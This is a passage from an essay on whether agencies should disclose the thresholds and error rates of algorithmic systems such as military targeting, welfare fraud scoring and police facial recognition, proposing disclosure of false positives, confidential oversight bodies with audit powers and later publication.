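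Militaries have a stronger case for secrecy. If an enemy knew that strikes expected to kill more than 20 civilians needed a general's approval, it could keep 21 civilians near each commander. Reports that Project Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow could also help an enemy decide when to move its vehicles.

These arguments apply less to thresholds than to the list of characteristics that raise a fraud score. The list is useful to a cheat, but the threshold alone is much less so, because claimants do not know their own scores. An organised gang can also work out roughly where the threshold lies by submitting many applications and noting which ones the agency delays. A wanted man gains little from knowing that London's cameras use a threshold of 0.64, since he cannot calculate how closely his face in a crowd will match his custody photograph. The Metropolitan Police have disclosed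 that setting and still make hundreds of arrests a year with the cameras.

An agency could publish its false positives and keep the details of its misses confidential. Targets could learn how to escape from a table of misses by weather or camera angle, but not from a count of innocent people flagged last year. Somebody independent would still have to see both kinds of error, because an agency can always reduce its false positives by catching fewer of the people it is looking for.

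The usual compromise is confidential disclosure to an outside body, as in the AI Act's closed register. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, already oversees secret surveillance and publishes general findings. A similar body could receive an agency's threshold, error counts and log of changes, and announce only whether the agency had stayed within its limit.

Such a body can check only what it receives. For more than a year, nobody told the ICO about the bias in the police database software. The IMA's inquiry into the DWP's advances model relied on classified information, so outsiders still cannot tell why the model flags so many foreign nationals. A confidential checker therefore needs the power to demand records and rerun tests, and enough freedom to explain its conclusions.

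Agencies can also publish later. A threshold or casualty limit that was sensitive during an operation is usually less sensitive once it has changed, and investigators can describe a mistake without revealing current methods. The Pentagon did this after the 2021 Kabul strike but has not yet done so for the Minab strike.
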